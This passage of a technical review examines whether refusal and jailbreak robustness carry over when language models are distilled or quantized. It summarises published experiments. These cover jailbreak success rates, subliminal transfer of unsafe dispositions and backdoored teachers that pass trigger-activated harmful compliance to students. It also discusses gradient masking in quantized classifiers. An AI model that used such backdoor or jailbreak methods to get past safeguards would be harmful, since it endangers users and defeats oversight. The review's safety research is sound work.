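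On 50 prompts, the judge marked 86% of the student's answers as unsafe, compared with 66% of the teacher's and 46% of the untuned model's. Jahan and Sun also report how often each pair of models got the same verdict. The student and teacher got different verdicts on ten prompts. Since the student gave 43 unsafe answers and the teacher 33, the student's answer must have been the unsafe one in all ten cases. McNemar's test on these counts gives z = 3.2, so 50 prompts are enough to show that the student was less safe than its teacher. On a larger set of 5,000 generated prompts, the unsafe rates were 65% for the student, 49% for the teacher and 48% for the untuned model.

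The untuned model had little alignment to lose, although Jahan and Sun describe the result as a collapse of alignment. The untuned model gave substantive answers to 78% of the 50 requests, and the student gave them to 94%. Refusals therefore fell by 16 points, while unsafe answers rose by 40. Much of that increase probably came from requests that the untuned model had tried to answer without producing anything harmful. This calculation is rough because the two measures conflict for the teacher, which supposedly gave substantive answers to 14% of the requests and unsafe answers to 66%.

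The best-known students of this kind come from DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, which trained several smaller models on reasoning written by its large R1 model. Yi, Cong and colleagues (2025), in *Behind the Tip of Efficiency*, studied 13 small models and three larger ones, including the 8B student that DeepSeek made from Llama. They compared it with Llama3-8B:

| Test | R1-distilled Llama, 8B | Llama3-8B |
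|---|---|---|
| Plain harmful requests, average of five datasets | 47.4% | 5.9% |
| GCG, an optimized suffix | 42.0% | 16.0% |
| DeepInception, nested fictional scenes | 44.0% | 6.0% |
| AutoDAN, evolved long prompts | 54.0% | 57.0% |
| Translation into other languages | 12.5% | 7.8% |
| ArtPrompt, a word drawn in characters | 3.9% | 18.0% |
| Average of the five jailbreaks | 31.3% | 21.0% |

The distilled model answered eight times as many plain harmful requests as the comparison model. Yi and colleagues attribute this to "biased knowledge distillation" that weakened Llama's safety. But DeepSeek started from a pretrained Llama, whereas the comparison model refuses like one with safety training. The comparison therefore shows that a customer who switches to the distilled model gets a much less safe one, but it doesn't measure how much distillation reduced refusal.

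The jailbreak results are closer, and the distilled model did better on two of the five jailbreaks. On average, it was also safer under a jailbreak than under a plain request, which suggests that some jailbreaks confused it.

The same problem is more pronounced in Wang and colleagues' survey of 59 small models, which included two R1 students that DeepSeek made from Qwen's mathematics models. The 1.5B student answered 27.1% of plain harmful requests, and the 7B student answered 51.4%. Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, an ordinary chat model from the same generation, answered 14.3%.

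Averaged over all 12 tests, however, the 1.5B student's ASR was only 28.9%, lower than that of any Qwen chat model in the survey, including Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct at 43.2%. AutoDAN succeeded 25.7% of the time against the student and 72.9% against that chat model. Crescendo, the multi-turn attack, succeeded 18.6% of the time against the student and 47.1% against the chat model. A developer who looked only at the average would choose the distilled model, but its results on plain requests would lead them to reject it, and those results are the better guide to refusal for a model this small.

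The token limit may also have affected the lower figures. Wang and colleagues cut off every response after 512 tokens, and a reasoning model can use that many working through a request before it begins its answer. Some attacks that counted as failures might have succeeded with a higher limit.

### Token probabilities or finished answers

DeepSeek's student models and the medical student model learned from their teachers' finished text, which is called response-based distillation. Budathoki and colleagues also used the teacher's token probabilities, so their distillation was logit-based. Developers who distill from a commercial model can often use only the response-based method, because many such services return only text.

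Both methods made students less safe in an anonymous conference submission, *To Distill or Not to Distill*, but logit-based distillation, which trains students on the teacher's probabilities, did 50% more damage. Probabilities carry more information, so they might have been expected to preserve more of the teacher's caution. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026) report the submission's results in *Response-Based Knowledge Distillation for Multilingual Jailbreak Prevention Unwittingly Compromises Safety*, but don't specify whether the 50% is a relative increase or a difference in percentage points. The submission attributes the damage to greater uncertainty about individual tokens during safety tests and to drift in the meaning of the students' answers.

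The results of Budathoki and colleagues allow a partial check, because they also trained each student on the human-written answers alone. Their AdvBench and JailbreakBench figures for that training appear to mix fractions with percentages, but the other two benchmarks are usable. With the chat template:

| Student | SORRY-Bench, answers only | SORRY-Bench, with teacher's probabilities | HarmBench, answers only | HarmBench, with teacher's probabilities |
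|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA | 28.7% | 30.9% | 22.5% | 39.8% |
| Gemma | 53.2% | 51.4% | 13.3% | 19.6% |
| Qwen | 41.7% | 41.0% | 31.9% | 30.8% |

Adding the teacher's probabilities made LLaMA and Gemma clearly worse on HarmBench and otherwise changed little. People wrote the answers, so this isn't a direct test of response-based distillation, but the results don't support a general penalty of 50%. Gemma got worse on SORRY-Bench by just as much without a teacher, so ordinary fine-tuning on harmless examples can cause this loss on its own.

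The loss function also mattered. With reverse KL, LLaMA's HarmBench ASR after chat-template distillation was 26.6% instead of 39.8%, and Gemma's ASR on SORRY-Bench was 41.3% instead of 51.4%. Task scores rose slightly too. Of the changes Budathoki and colleagues tried, this is one of the few that reduced the damage without lowering ability.

### Why refusal weakens

Wang and colleagues think the cause is distillation data without safety examples. When given harmful requests, the R1 students nearly always began their reasoning by treating the request as an ordinary problem to solve. To check this explanation, they tested two other 1.5B students of the R1 family, STAR-1 and RealSafe, whose training data included reasoning about safety. Their average attack success rates were 6.7% and 1.6%, respectively, compared with 28.9% for the plain student.

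These results show that a model of this size can learn to refuse well from suitable data. They are weaker evidence about what went wrong in the plain student, because adding safety examples would probably lower ASR whatever the cause. The model should also be tested on harmless requests, because one with an ASR as low as 1.6% may be refusing too much.

Missing safety data can't fully explain the loss of refusal in students that already refused. Budathoki and colleagues trained Gemma on the same harmless examples each time, yet its SORRY-Bench ASR rose by 35 points with one template and 3 with the other. Forgetting explains this better. Training on many helpful answers in the format in which the model had learned to refuse would weaken the link between that format and refusal. Forgetting would also explain why plain-template students lost more refusal under plain prompts. The changes in the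 refusal direction may be how this forgetting appears inside the model rather than a separate cause.

The pretrained students had little refusal behavior to forget. Distillation taught them to follow instructions and gave them knowledge to answer with, but nothing in the data taught them when to decline. A developer who starts from one of these students therefore has to add refusal training.

A student can also inherit unsafe behaviour from its teacher, even when the training data look harmless. *Quantifying Subliminal Behavioral Transfer Ratios in Language Model Distillation* weakened the refusals of two chat models by altering their internal activations, then distilled students from them using only benign data. The transfer ratio, which relates the student's change to the teacher's, reached 0.61 for Qwen2.5-7B. Llama-2-7B showed little transfer until the alteration passed a threshold, after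 which the ratio was about 0.3.

*Subliminal Transfer of Unsafe Behaviors in AI Agent Distillation* (2026) found a similar effect in models that use software tools. Students trained on filtered data from an unsafe teacher showed the unsafe behaviour 34.3 points more often in one setting, though the increase varied widely between training runs. Their scores on general knowledge and mathematics stayed close to the baseline, so ordinary capability tests would not have revealed the problem.

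Both experiments used teachers that researchers had deliberately made unsafe. A teacher with its safety training intact should pass on much less unsafe behavior. But developers often fine-tune the teacher on the target task first to get better training data, and this may accidentally weaken its refusals. Checking that data for harmful content would not reveal the weakened refusals.

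## Distilling a language model so that its safety carries over

A student model distilled only for ability may not learn to refuse harmful requests. A developer who wants it to refuse has to train it to, either on safe answers written by the teacher or by having the teacher score the student's own answers. Both methods have produced safer small models. It is much less clear that the safety came from the teacher's robustness, because hardly any of the experiments distill a robust large model into a smaller one and then attack both.

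### Training on a safe teacher's refusals

The obvious way to transfer safety is to fine-tune the student on a safe model's refusals of harmful prompts. Zhang and colleagues tried this with OpenAI's o1-mini as the teacher. They collected its answers to about 28,000 harmful prompts in ten languages and used LoRA to fine-tune three chat models on those answers. They then tested the students on 3,150 other harmful prompts in ten languages, six of which were not in the training data. The teacher gave harmful answers to 3.1% of the test prompts.

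| Student | ASR: original | ASR: all refusals | ASR: simple refusals only | Maths: original | Maths: all refusals | Maths: simple refusals only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 12.5% | 13.9% | 5.9% | 70.4% | 62.6% | 61.5% |
| Gemma-2-2B | 5.0% | 21.6% | 12.0% | 60.6% | 53.0% | 55.3% |
| Qwen3-8B | 5.7% | 8.3% | 4.0% | 92.1% | 87.5% | 87.7% |

Training on the full set of refusals more than quadrupled Gemma's attack success rate (ASR). When Zhang and colleagues repeated the training with several random seeds, the increases for Gemma and Qwen persisted, but Llama's was not statistically significant.

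Part of the rise in Qwen's attack success rate (ASR) reflects better language skills rather than weaker refusal. Before training, 87% of its answers in Swahili were incoherent or irrelevant. Training lowered that share by about ten points, and the share of harmful answers rose by about the same amount. Better language skills are unlikely to explain Gemma's result, because its ASR also rose from 2.9% to 16.9% across Chinese, Italian and Vietnamese.

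Zhang and colleagues attribute some of the damage to the teacher's more elaborate answers. A judge model classed 57% of o1-mini's answers as simple refusals and 33% as "boundary" examples, which are safe but come close to harmful material. Some of these discuss controversial history, and others respond carefully to an unsafe role-play. Training on the simple refusals alone made Llama and Qwen safer than they were originally and roughly halved the damage to Gemma. This filtering also removed more than 40% of the data, so a random subset of the same size would make a fairer comparison.

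The boundary examples can't fully explain the rise in ASR, because Gemma's ASR still more than doubled when it trained only on plain refusals. Scores on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, fell by 4 to 9 points with or without the boundary examples, which suggests that the students were forgetting earlier training. Neither LoRA nor small size caused the rise, since Gemma's ASR reached 19.8% when all its weights were trainable, and ASR also rose by 0.9 to 8.4 points in three students with 12 to 14 billion parameters.

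### Teaching a small model when to reason

The same basic method worked better in *EASE* (Shi, Wang and colleagues, 2025), which used it as a baseline. Training three small chat models on a teacher's refusals lowered ASR on every test set. These models had much more room to improve, with original ASRs of 33% to 47% on WildJailbreak, a set of 2,000 disguised harmful requests. Zhang and colleagues started with models at 5% to 13% on their own test. Shi and colleagues also used a safety classifier to remove harmful answers from the training data.

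EASE itself goes further and teaches the student to reason about a request before answering, but only when the request looks like a jailbreak. It takes three steps:

1. A 14-billion-parameter reasoning model, the teacher, receives 10,000 harmful prompts, each with a written safety policy for that kind of request. The student trains on the teacher's reasoning and answers without seeing the policy.
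2. The developer runs the original student on 10,000 other jailbreak prompts and collects those that it answers harmfully.
3. The student trains again, on the teacher's reasoning for 1,500 of those prompts and on direct answers to 1,000 plain harmful requests and 1,750 ordinary tasks.

The third step saves computation. A model that reasons about everything is slow on a phone, and the original student could already refuse most plain harmful requests without reasoning.

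| Student | Training | ASR, WildJailbreak | ASR, DAN | Maths | Tokens per ordinary answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | Original | 42.8% | 8.4% | 63.8% | 29 |
| | Refusals | 23.3% | 6.1% | 63.0% | 30 |
| | Reasoning on every prompt | 11.7% | 2.2% | 62.7% | 317 |
| | EASE | 6.9% | 3.5% | 64.3% | 31 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | Original | 32.5% | 12.2% | 70.2% | 27 |
| | Refusals | 12.7% | 9.4% | 66.2% | 29 |
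| | Reasoning on every prompt | 11.1% | 5.6% | 69.9% | 340 |
| | EASE | 3.4% | 4.4% | 69.8% | 33 |

DAN is a collection of 1,405 jailbreaks from online platforms. The token counts come from HellaSwag, a test of common sense.

The WildJailbreak results somewhat overstate EASE's performance, since the prompts in its second step came from the same collection's training set. On DAN, the 1.5B student did slightly worse than one that reasoned about everything. Shi and colleagues also used PAIR, an attack in which another model keeps rewriting the prompt, and ASR fell from 36–42% to 0–2%. All the rates in that test are multiples of two percentage points, which suggests it used only 50 prompts. Zero successes in 50 attempts is compatible with a true rate of up to 6%.

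The EASE students reasoned on about 80% of the WildJailbreak prompts and on none of the general benchmark questions. This selectivity gives an attacker a new weakness to exploit, because a harmful request that doesn't look like a jailbreak may not trigger the reasoning. An adaptive attack on an EASE student should search for such requests, which the standard attacks in these tests don't specifically target.

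The choice of teacher mattered here too. For the 1.5B student, Shi and colleagues found that smaller reasoning models made better teachers than larger ones, down to a limit. A 7B teacher sometimes gave harmful answers, and its student did worse even after the classifier had removed them. *Dual-Adversarial Safety Alignment* (2026) reports that learning from two very large teachers made a 7B student much safer than learning from its own answers. The two findings are compatible, since a 7B student can probably follow more complicated reasoning than a 1.5B one. *Deliberative Alignment is Deep, but Uncertainty Remains* (2026) found that the student's safety depended on the teacher but did not rise in proportion to the teacher's size or ability. As with image classifiers, a developer should try several teachers instead of assuming that the strongest is best.

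### Scoring the student's own answers

Training on the teacher's text has a structural weakness. The student learns what to do after the words a safe teacher would write, but in use it has to continue from its own words, which may already have started to go wrong. On-policy distillation addresses this by letting the student write the answer and asking the teacher for its probabilities at every position. The usual loss is

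$$\mathbb{E}_{x\sim\mathcal{D},\ \hat y\sim q_\theta(\cdot\mid x)}\left[\sum_{l}\mathrm{KL}\big(q_\theta(\cdot\mid x,\hat y_{<l})\,\|\,p(\cdot\mid x,\hat y_{<l})\big)\right]$$

where x is a prompt, ŷ is the student's answer and ŷ<sub><l</sub> is the part of it before position l. As before, q<sub>θ</sub> stands for the student's probabilities and p for the teacher's. This is the reverse KL, with the student first, and it is large where the student gives a high probability to a token that the teacher considers unlikely.

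Suppose that the student starts answering a harmful request with "Sure, here". To keep the arithmetic short, assume that only two words are possible at each position:

| Position | Possible words | Student | Teacher | Reverse KL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First word | "Sure" / "Sorry" | 0.60 / 0.40 | 0.02 / 0.98 | 1.68 |
| Next word after "Sure" | "here" / "but" | 0.95 / 0.05 | 0.30 / 0.70 | 0.96 |

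The student learns from the first row to open with a refusal, and from the second to refuse even after it has started to comply. The teacher's own text would contain almost no examples of the second behavior, because the teacher begins with "Sure" only 2% of the time. Learning it could be valuable, because many jailbreaks work by getting the model to start complying.

The choice of distillation loss affects how often the student refuses. Strauss, Fowl and Razin (2026), in *Which Tokens, in What Order, and How Fast?*, trained a Qwen3-1.7B student with a Qwen3-8B teacher on 6,000 prompts, half of them harmful and half benign. When they trained the student to match the teacher token by token, its refusal rates on both kinds of prompt moved towards the teacher's. When they instead minimised the divergence over complete answers, the student refused nearly all the benign prompts, although the teacher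 refused only 17.5% of them.

The cause is that the whole-answer version also rewards openings after which the two models agree. Strauss and colleagues show that it acts like the token-level version with a distorted teacher,

$$\tilde p(v)\ \propto\ p(v)\,e^{-K(v)}$$

where K(v) is the reverse KL between the two models' continuations after token v. Imagine a benign request that the teacher would answer helpfully 80% of the time. Helpful answers vary a lot, so K might be 5 after a helpful opening. Refusals are short and formulaic, so K might be 1 after a refusal. The weights become 0.8·e<sup>−5</sup> = 0.005 and 0.2·e<sup>−1</sup> = 0.074, and the student trains as if its teacher refused 93% of the time. An evaluator who measured only ASR would see a large improvement.

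Reverse KL can also be slow to teach a behaviour that the student almost never shows, because its push on a token is proportional to the student's current probability for that token. If the teacher opens with a refusal 90% of the time and the student 0.1% of the time, the push is about 0.009, compared with 0.9 under forward KL, which puts the teacher's distribution first. Strauss and colleagues confirmed the slowdown with a 1.5B student learning programming interfaces released after its training. When the student already had some competence, reverse KL did as well or better. They did not test refusal, but a pretrained student that hardly ever refuses is in a similar position to the 1.5B student, so forward KL or an equal mixture of the two may suit it better.

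In several recent methods, the teacher is a copy of the student that refuses more because it has extra safety instructions or an adjustment to its internal activations. *SafeSteer* (2026) applies the loss only to tokens related to safety, because applying it to the whole vocabulary lowered scores in mathematics and coding. In *EOPSA* (2026), the student became safer than its original teacher, and replacing the teacher with the improved student every 100 steps raised the share of blocked attacks from 83% to 92%. A developer could use such methods to restore a variant's safety after shrinking it, but that safety would come from the new training rather than from the parent model.

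### Safety that survives later fine-tuning

A student can also inherit resistance to changes in its weights. In *Can Native Safety Travel?*, Shang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) started from SafeLM-1.7B, whose developers had built safety into its pretraining by rewriting risky web pages as safer text, refusals or educational articles. Shang and colleagues call this native safety, because it comes from pretraining and holds up better under later fine-tuning than safety added afterwards.

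The student was SmolLM2-1.7B, an ordinary model with the same design as the teacher. It trained on the teacher's scores of its own answers and, with less weight, on normal instruction data. Shang and colleagues then fine-tuned the student on school mathematics and measured the attack success rate (ASR) on four sets of harmful requests before and after this fine-tuning.

| Model | ASR before | ASR after | Rise in points | General ability |
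|---|---|---|---|---|
| SafeLM-1.7B with safety post-training | 0.2% | 0.8% | 0.64 | 27.4% |
| Student, ordinary safety post-training | 2.6% | 14.2% | 11.58 | 48.0% |
| Student, on-policy from an ordinary safety-trained teacher | 1.8% | 15.8% | 14.04 | 48.1% |
| Student, off-policy from SafeLM | 0.3% | 15.5% | 15.16 | 46.5% |
| Student, on-policy from SafeLM | 0.2% | 5.2% | 5.00 | 48.2% |

The two students of SafeLM looked almost equally safe before fine-tuning. The difference appeared only afterwards, when the off-policy student was more fragile than one with ordinary safety post-training. A developer whose customers will fine-tune the variant therefore needs to test it both before and after fine-tuning.

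Native safety survived only when the teacher was safety-pretrained and the student was trained on-policy. The on-policy version used reverse KL as its loss and the off-policy version used forward KL, so the experiment doesn't show how much of the gap between them comes from letting the student write the answers.

These experiments do not directly test compression, because the teacher was never larger than its students. The other two students, Llama models with 3 and 8 billion parameters, were larger than the teacher and kept less of the benefit. Their rises were 9.9 and 11.4 points, compared with 18.2 and 16.2 after ordinary post-training. They also divide text into tokens differently from the teacher, so the method had to match up stretches of text before comparing probabilities. A smaller variant usually shares its parent's tokenizer and would avoid that problem, but the effect of its lower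 capacity remains untested.

The best student inherited only part of its teacher's resistance to harmful fine-tuning. When harmful examples made up 10% of the fine-tuning data, the student's ASR on a separate test was 51%, compared with 57% after ordinary post-training. At 20%, the student no longer had an advantage, while the teacher's ASR was still only 23%. All these tests measure whether a model still refuses after its weights are changed, which is a different property from resistance to jailbreaks.

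### What text carries and what probabilities carry

The failure of the off-policy student raises the more general question of what kinds of behaviour a student can pick up from a teacher's text. In *Selective Transfer through Sequence Distillation*, Mansurov, Bolatzhanova and colleagues (2026) compared two hidden properties. They gave some teachers knowledge of benchmark questions, and trained others to refuse any request containing a trigger but otherwise behave normally. Students then learned from either the teacher's text or its token probabilities. The prompts were either everyday questions from Dolly or requests for number sequences.

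Students picked up benchmark knowledge from text generated by a teacher that had seen the benchmark. On ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, a 0.6B Qwen student's score rose from 50.0% to 57.3% when it was trained on the teacher's answers to Dolly questions, and from 50.0% to 56.3% when it was trained only on the teacher's number sequences. Training on number sequences from a teacher that had not seen the benchmark gave 47.4%. The evidence from GPQA, a harder science test, is weaker. Number sequences raised scores by 3 points on average, but in the one student that Mansurov and colleagues checked, sequences from a teacher that had not seen GPQA raised the score by 2.

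The triggered refusal behaved quite differently. The table shows how often students refused requests with the most transferable trigger, after training on Dolly questions:

| Student | Teacher | Original student | Trained on text | Trained on probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | Same size | 0.0% | 3.0% | 69.0% |
| Qwen3-0.6B | Qwen3-1.7B | 0.0% | 0.0% | 19.0% |
| Gemma-4B | Same size | 1.5% | 1.5% | 85.5% |
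| Gemma-2B | Gemma-4B | 1.5% | 0.0% | 56.5% |

Training on the teacher's probabilities passed on much of its safety, while training on its text passed on essentially none. The highest figure, 85.5%, is for a student as large as its teacher, and both smaller students inherited much less. Most results come from a single training run, but the gap between the two columns is far too large to be due to chance.

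The explanation is that the teacher's text and its probabilities carry different information. Benchmark training shifts the teacher's probabilities slightly in many places, which leaves traces in all its text. A triggered refusal leaves ordinary text unchanged but can show up in the probabilities, because the teacher may make a refusal slightly more likely without ever writing one. The trigger that transferred best was made of common words that also occurred in the Dolly questions, so the teacher's probabilities reflected part of the behaviour. With the other three triggers, students trained on probabilities refused only 7% to 46% of the time.

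### Is resistance to jailbreaks a conditional property?

These results suggest that resistance to rare attack prompts may behave like a triggered refusal, though Mansurov and colleagues did not test this. A robust teacher and a fragile one can give the same answers to everyday questions and differ only under attack. If so, training a student on ordinary text from a robust teacher would pass on almost none of its robustness, and training on the teacher's probabilities would pass on more. Adding attack prompts to the distillation data would help with either method, and smaller students would inherit less.

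Some of the evidence fits this. DeepSeek's small reasoning models, which learned from text with few safety examples, answer many harmful requests. The EASE students also learned from text, but their data included jailbreaks, and they became much more resistant to them. Shang's off-policy student may be another case, since its safety was less durable than that of the student trained on its own answers.

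Other results weaken or limit this inference. When Budathoki and colleagues added the teacher's probabilities to training on Dolly, the students became no safer and in two cases clearly less safe, though the teachers may already have become less likely to refuse harmful requests. Zhang and colleagues used thousands of harmful prompts, and Gemma still became less safe, so exposure to such prompts is not enough to carry safety over.

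The analogy is also imperfect because a triggered refusal is one narrow response to one pattern, whereas resisting jailbreaks probably relies on a general ability to recognize harm, and distilling on ordinary text may pass on some of that ability. In *Jailbreak Transferability Emerges from Shared Representations* (2025), distilling a student on data with no answers to harmful requests made jailbreaks developed on it succeed more often on other models. The harmless data had evidently made the student's weaknesses more like its teacher's. Evaluators therefore have reason to try a jailbreak found on a distilled variant on the parent as well.

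The inference is plausible but unproven. It gives developers a reason to include attack prompts in the distillation data and, if they have access to the teacher's probabilities on those prompts, to use them.

### Dispositions that pass through ordinary answers

Broad tendencies can pass from teacher to student without attack prompts. In *Imprinting*, Tang and Yen (2026) fine-tuned two copies of a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model on 22 short scenarios, making one copy more likely to accept harm to people and the other less likely. Both copies then answered the same science and reasoning questions, and Tang and Yen used only the correct answers to train three smaller students of 7 to 8 billion parameters, two of them from other model families.

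They measured the effect with ManagerBench, in which the model must choose between achieving a business goal and avoiding a stated risk of harm. A Qwen2.5-7B student avoided harm in 59% of the scenarios after learning from the harm-avoiding teacher and in 31% after learning from the harm-accepting one. For Granite-4.1-8B, the figures were 52% and 28%. Nothing in the training data concerned safety. The effect was weaker and less consistent with a second family of teachers, based on a Mistral model.

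The disposition also transferred to the students during on-policy distillation, in which the teachers only scored the students' own answers to knowledge questions. Students of the two teachers differed by 7 points for Qwen and 9 points for Granite in this setting.

Tang and Yen found no consistent effect on HarmBench or SORRY-Bench. But the two teachers barely differed on those tests, so the result doesn't rule out that a student can learn refusal from a teacher's ordinary answers.

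Part of the signal is in the roughly 2% of positions in the teachers' answers where the two teachers would have chosen different next tokens, often ordinary words such as "how" or "rather". When Tang and Yen left these positions out of the training loss, the gap between the two students shrank by 59% for Granite and 29% for Qwen. Having another model rewrite the answers did not remove the gap.

Later safety training did not remove the difference either. Direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a model to prefer the better of two answers, raised harm avoidance in every student. But the Qwen student of the harm-accepting teacher avoided harm only 39% of the time, compared with 52% for the student of the unmodified teacher. DPO also made the students refuse more often, lowering the success rate of HarmBench attacks on the Granite students to 0.5%.

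Supervised fine-tuning on the same safety prompts instead raised HarmBench ASR in the students of the unmodified teacher, from 21% to 60% for Qwen and from 9% to 65% for Granite. Together with the results of Zhang and colleagues, this is a good reason to test a student again after every round of safety training.

### A compromised teacher

A teacher can also pass on behaviour that someone has hidden in it. In *Does On-Policy Distillation for Safety Pose Backdoor Risks?*, Luo, Qi and colleagues (2026) used teachers that normally refused harmful requests but answered them when the prompt contained a secret trigger. They distilled these teachers on-policy into clean students and included the trigger in a small share of the training prompts.

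The students inherited both behaviours. The worst result for a student smaller than its teacher came from a 1.5B model with a 3B teacher, which gave harmful answers to about 98% of requests with the trigger and less than 2% of those without it. Most students refused ordinary harmful requests more often than before distillation, so a standard safety test would have shown an improvement. Longer training often made the hidden behaviour appear in students that had seemed free of it. Limiting the size of the updates delayed the transfer in several settings but did not reliably prevent it.

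The attack works only if the teacher is compromised and the distillation data contains triggered prompts. A company that distills its own parent model on prompts it controls is therefore much less exposed than one that downloads a "safe" teacher and a public dataset. Mansurov's results suggest that training on text alone would reduce the risk if no triggered prompts get into the data, but the developer would lose the benefits of on-policy training.

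Luo and colleagues show that on-policy distillation can transfer a conditional behaviour to a smaller model when the condition appears in the prompts. Smaller students generally needed more such prompts than students of the teacher's size. Resistance to jailbreaks might transfer in the same way.

### The missing test

The most direct test would be to adversarially train a large language model, distill it into a smaller one and attack both. No published experiment appears to have done this with a model that generates text. *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, states that distillation can pass on part of a robust teacher's robustness, but it bases this claim on earlier work.

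The closest experiment is older and used a text classifier. *RoSearch* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2021) trained BERT, a language model, to label film reviews as positive or negative. The attack it used, TextFooler, changes words in a review until the label flips.

| Model | Parameters | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 110 million | 92.3% | 12.4% |
| BERT, adversarially trained | 110 million | 92.1% | 21.3% |
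| Student of ordinary BERT | 6.4 million | 89.0% | 7.1% |
| Student of adversarially trained BERT | 6.4 million | 87.5% | 7.3% |
| Same, with adversarial examples in the data | 6.4 million | 86.5% | 7.9% |
| Student of ordinary BERT, adversarially trained afterwards | 6.4 million | 73.4% | 22.0% |

The student inherited almost none of the teacher's robustness. Adversarial training after distillation made it as robust as the teacher, but lowered its clean accuracy by almost 16 points, whereas BERT had lost only 0.2.

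This result doesn't support broad conclusions. The teacher was not very robust, and the student had less than a sixteenth as many parameters. The adversarial examples in the distillation data came from attacks on the teacher, not on the student as it learned. Such examples had barely helped image classifiers either.

Guo and colleagues responded by searching for better student designs and found one with 24 million parameters that reached 45.8% robust accuracy and 84.1% clean accuracy. They used the TextFooler attack both to choose this design and to test it, so it may be less robust to other attacks.

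For generative models, *Adversarial Self-Distillation* (2026) is closest to the method that worked for images. The student trains on its own answers to jailbreak prompts, which the teacher scores. But the teacher and student are the same size and differ in the context they receive, so the paper doesn't test compression either.

A suitable experiment would start with two teacher models of the same design, one adversarially trained against jailbreaks and the other given only ordinary safety training. Researchers would distill each teacher into a copy of the same small model, using the same prompts, then develop attacks against each student separately. If the first teacher's student resisted more attacks and answered just as many harmless questions, its extra robustness would have come from its teacher. A third student, adversarially trained without a teacher, would serve as the baseline.

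## Quantizing a robust model

A quantized variant starts much closer to its parent than a distilled student does, because it has the same layers and nearly the same weights. In image classifiers, the robustness gained from adversarial training largely survives post-training quantization down to 4 bits. The evidence on language models is more limited and more mixed. Some 4-bit models answer more harmful requests than their parents and others answer fewer, and the most direct test of an adversarially trained language model used only 40 prompts. For both kinds of model, the largest losses of robustness came from methods that retrain the model while quantizing it.

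### Rounding can erase or enlarge a perturbation

Quantization can round a network's weights, its activations (the signals each layer passes to the next) or both. Rounding the activations can directly remove or enlarge an attacker's perturbation. Suppose activations round to the nearest 0.1. If an attack moves an activation from 0.31 to 0.34, both values round to 0.3 and the perturbation disappears. If it moves one from 0.34 to 0.36, the values round to 0.3 and 0.4, so a change of 0.02 becomes 0.1.

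Lin, Gan and Han (2019), in *Defensive Quantization*, measured which effect was stronger. They ran 128 CIFAR-10 images through a classifier, both clean and under attack, and compared the activations after the first layer:

$$D=\frac{\|A-A^{\text{adv}}\|_2}{\|A\|_2}$$

A and A<sup>adv</sup> are the activations on the clean and attacked images. Rounding to 3 bits reduced D when the attacker could change each pixel by up to about 3/255, and increased it when larger changes were allowed.

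A perturbation that is small in the image can also grow on its way through the network, which Lin and colleagues call error amplification. The Lipschitz constant of a layer is the largest factor by which it can enlarge the difference between two inputs. For a network of L layers φ<sub>1</sub> to φ<sub>L</sub>,

$$\text{Lip}(f)\le\prod_{i=1}^{L}\text{Lip}(\phi_i)$$

If each of 16 layers enlarges a perturbation by a factor of 1.2, it ends up more than 18 times as large. Rounding might have erased it in the first layer, but by the later layers it is big enough to push activations across rounding boundaries. Lin and colleagues measured worse amplification at fewer bits.

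Lin and colleagues concluded that ordinary quantization makes a classifier less robust. At 5 bits, accuracy on clean images was almost unchanged (94.7%, compared with 94.8% at full precision), but accuracy under attack fell from 39.3% to 30.2%. At 2 bits, accuracy under attack was 8.5%. But these accuracies under attack were measured with a one-step attack. Under an iterative attack with the same budget, the full-precision network's accuracy was only 1%. It had almost no robustness to lose, so the experiment shows only that a weak attack worked better on the quantized versions.

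Their remedy keeps the amplification down by adding a penalty to the training loss:

$$\frac{\beta}{2}\sum_{l}\big\|W_l^{\top}W_l-I\big\|^2$$

W<sub>l</sub> is the weight matrix of layer l, I is the identity matrix and β sets the strength of the penalty. When the penalty is zero, the matrix preserves lengths, so it cannot enlarge a perturbation. An ordinary classifier with the penalty and 1-bit activations had only 4% accuracy under the iterative attack. When Lin and colleagues combined both with adversarial training, robust accuracy was 50%, compared with 44% for adversarial training alone. Much of this gain may come from the penalty, which also raised a full-precision network's accuracy under the one-step attack from 39.3% to 49.1%.

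*Investigating the Impact of Quantization on Adversarial Robustness* (Li, Meng and colleagues, 2024) later found that quantization helped only against tiny perturbations. With a perturbation budget of 1/255, rounding the activations of an ordinary classifier to 2 bits raised its accuracy under attack by 33 points, and rounding the weights raised it by 7. At 8/255, the classifiers had no useful robustness at any precision.

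### High scores from weak attacks

Many low-precision networks look robust because the attack fails for technical reasons. Bernhard, Moellic and Dutertre (2019), in *Impact of Low-bitwidth Quantization on the Adversarial Robustness for Embedded Neural Networks*, trained ordinary classifiers at 1 to 4 bits and attacked them in five ways. The table gives accuracy under four of the attacks on CIFAR-10:

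| Network | One-step gradient attack | Iterative gradient attack | Carlini–Wagner attack | SPSA, no gradients |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full precision | 12% | 7% | 3% | 0% |
| 1-bit weights | 11% | 7% | 5% | 0% |
| 1-bit weights and activations | 66% | 66% | 11% | 16% |

Rounding only the weights made no clear difference to robustness. The network with 1-bit activations looked far more robust under the two ordinary gradient attacks, but SPSA, an attack that uses only the network's outputs, lowered its accuracy to 16%. It is a standard sign of gradient masking when such an attack succeeds more often than gradient attacks do.

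The fifth attack estimates the slope by nudging the input and watching the output. It cut the full-precision network's accuracy to 0%, but a network with 2-bit weights and activations still had 83% accuracy under the attack. Bernhard and colleagues explain that rounding makes the output change in steps, so the estimated slope is often zero or far too large.

In experiments, adversarial examples built at one precision often failed at another. Rounding can map the clean and attacked values to the same number, and the gradients at the two precisions can point in different directions. A developer who tests a quantized variant only on adversarial examples built for its parent may therefore overestimate the variant's robustness.

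Gupta and Ajanthan (2020), in *Improved Gradient based Adversarial Attacks for Quantized Networks*, found gradient masking even in classifiers where only the weights were binary. A ResNet-18 had 27.0% accuracy under a 20-step attack and 17.9% when they restarted the attack from 20 random points. An improved attack reduced its accuracy to zero. For a VGG-16 with binary weights and activations, the improved attack reduced accuracy from 78.0% to almost zero.

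The cause was the one that had misled evaluators of defensive distillation, which is that very large logits leave no usable slope. The attack follows the gradient of the loss with respect to the image,

$$\nabla_x\ell=\beta\,\big(p(\beta)-y\big)^{\top}J$$

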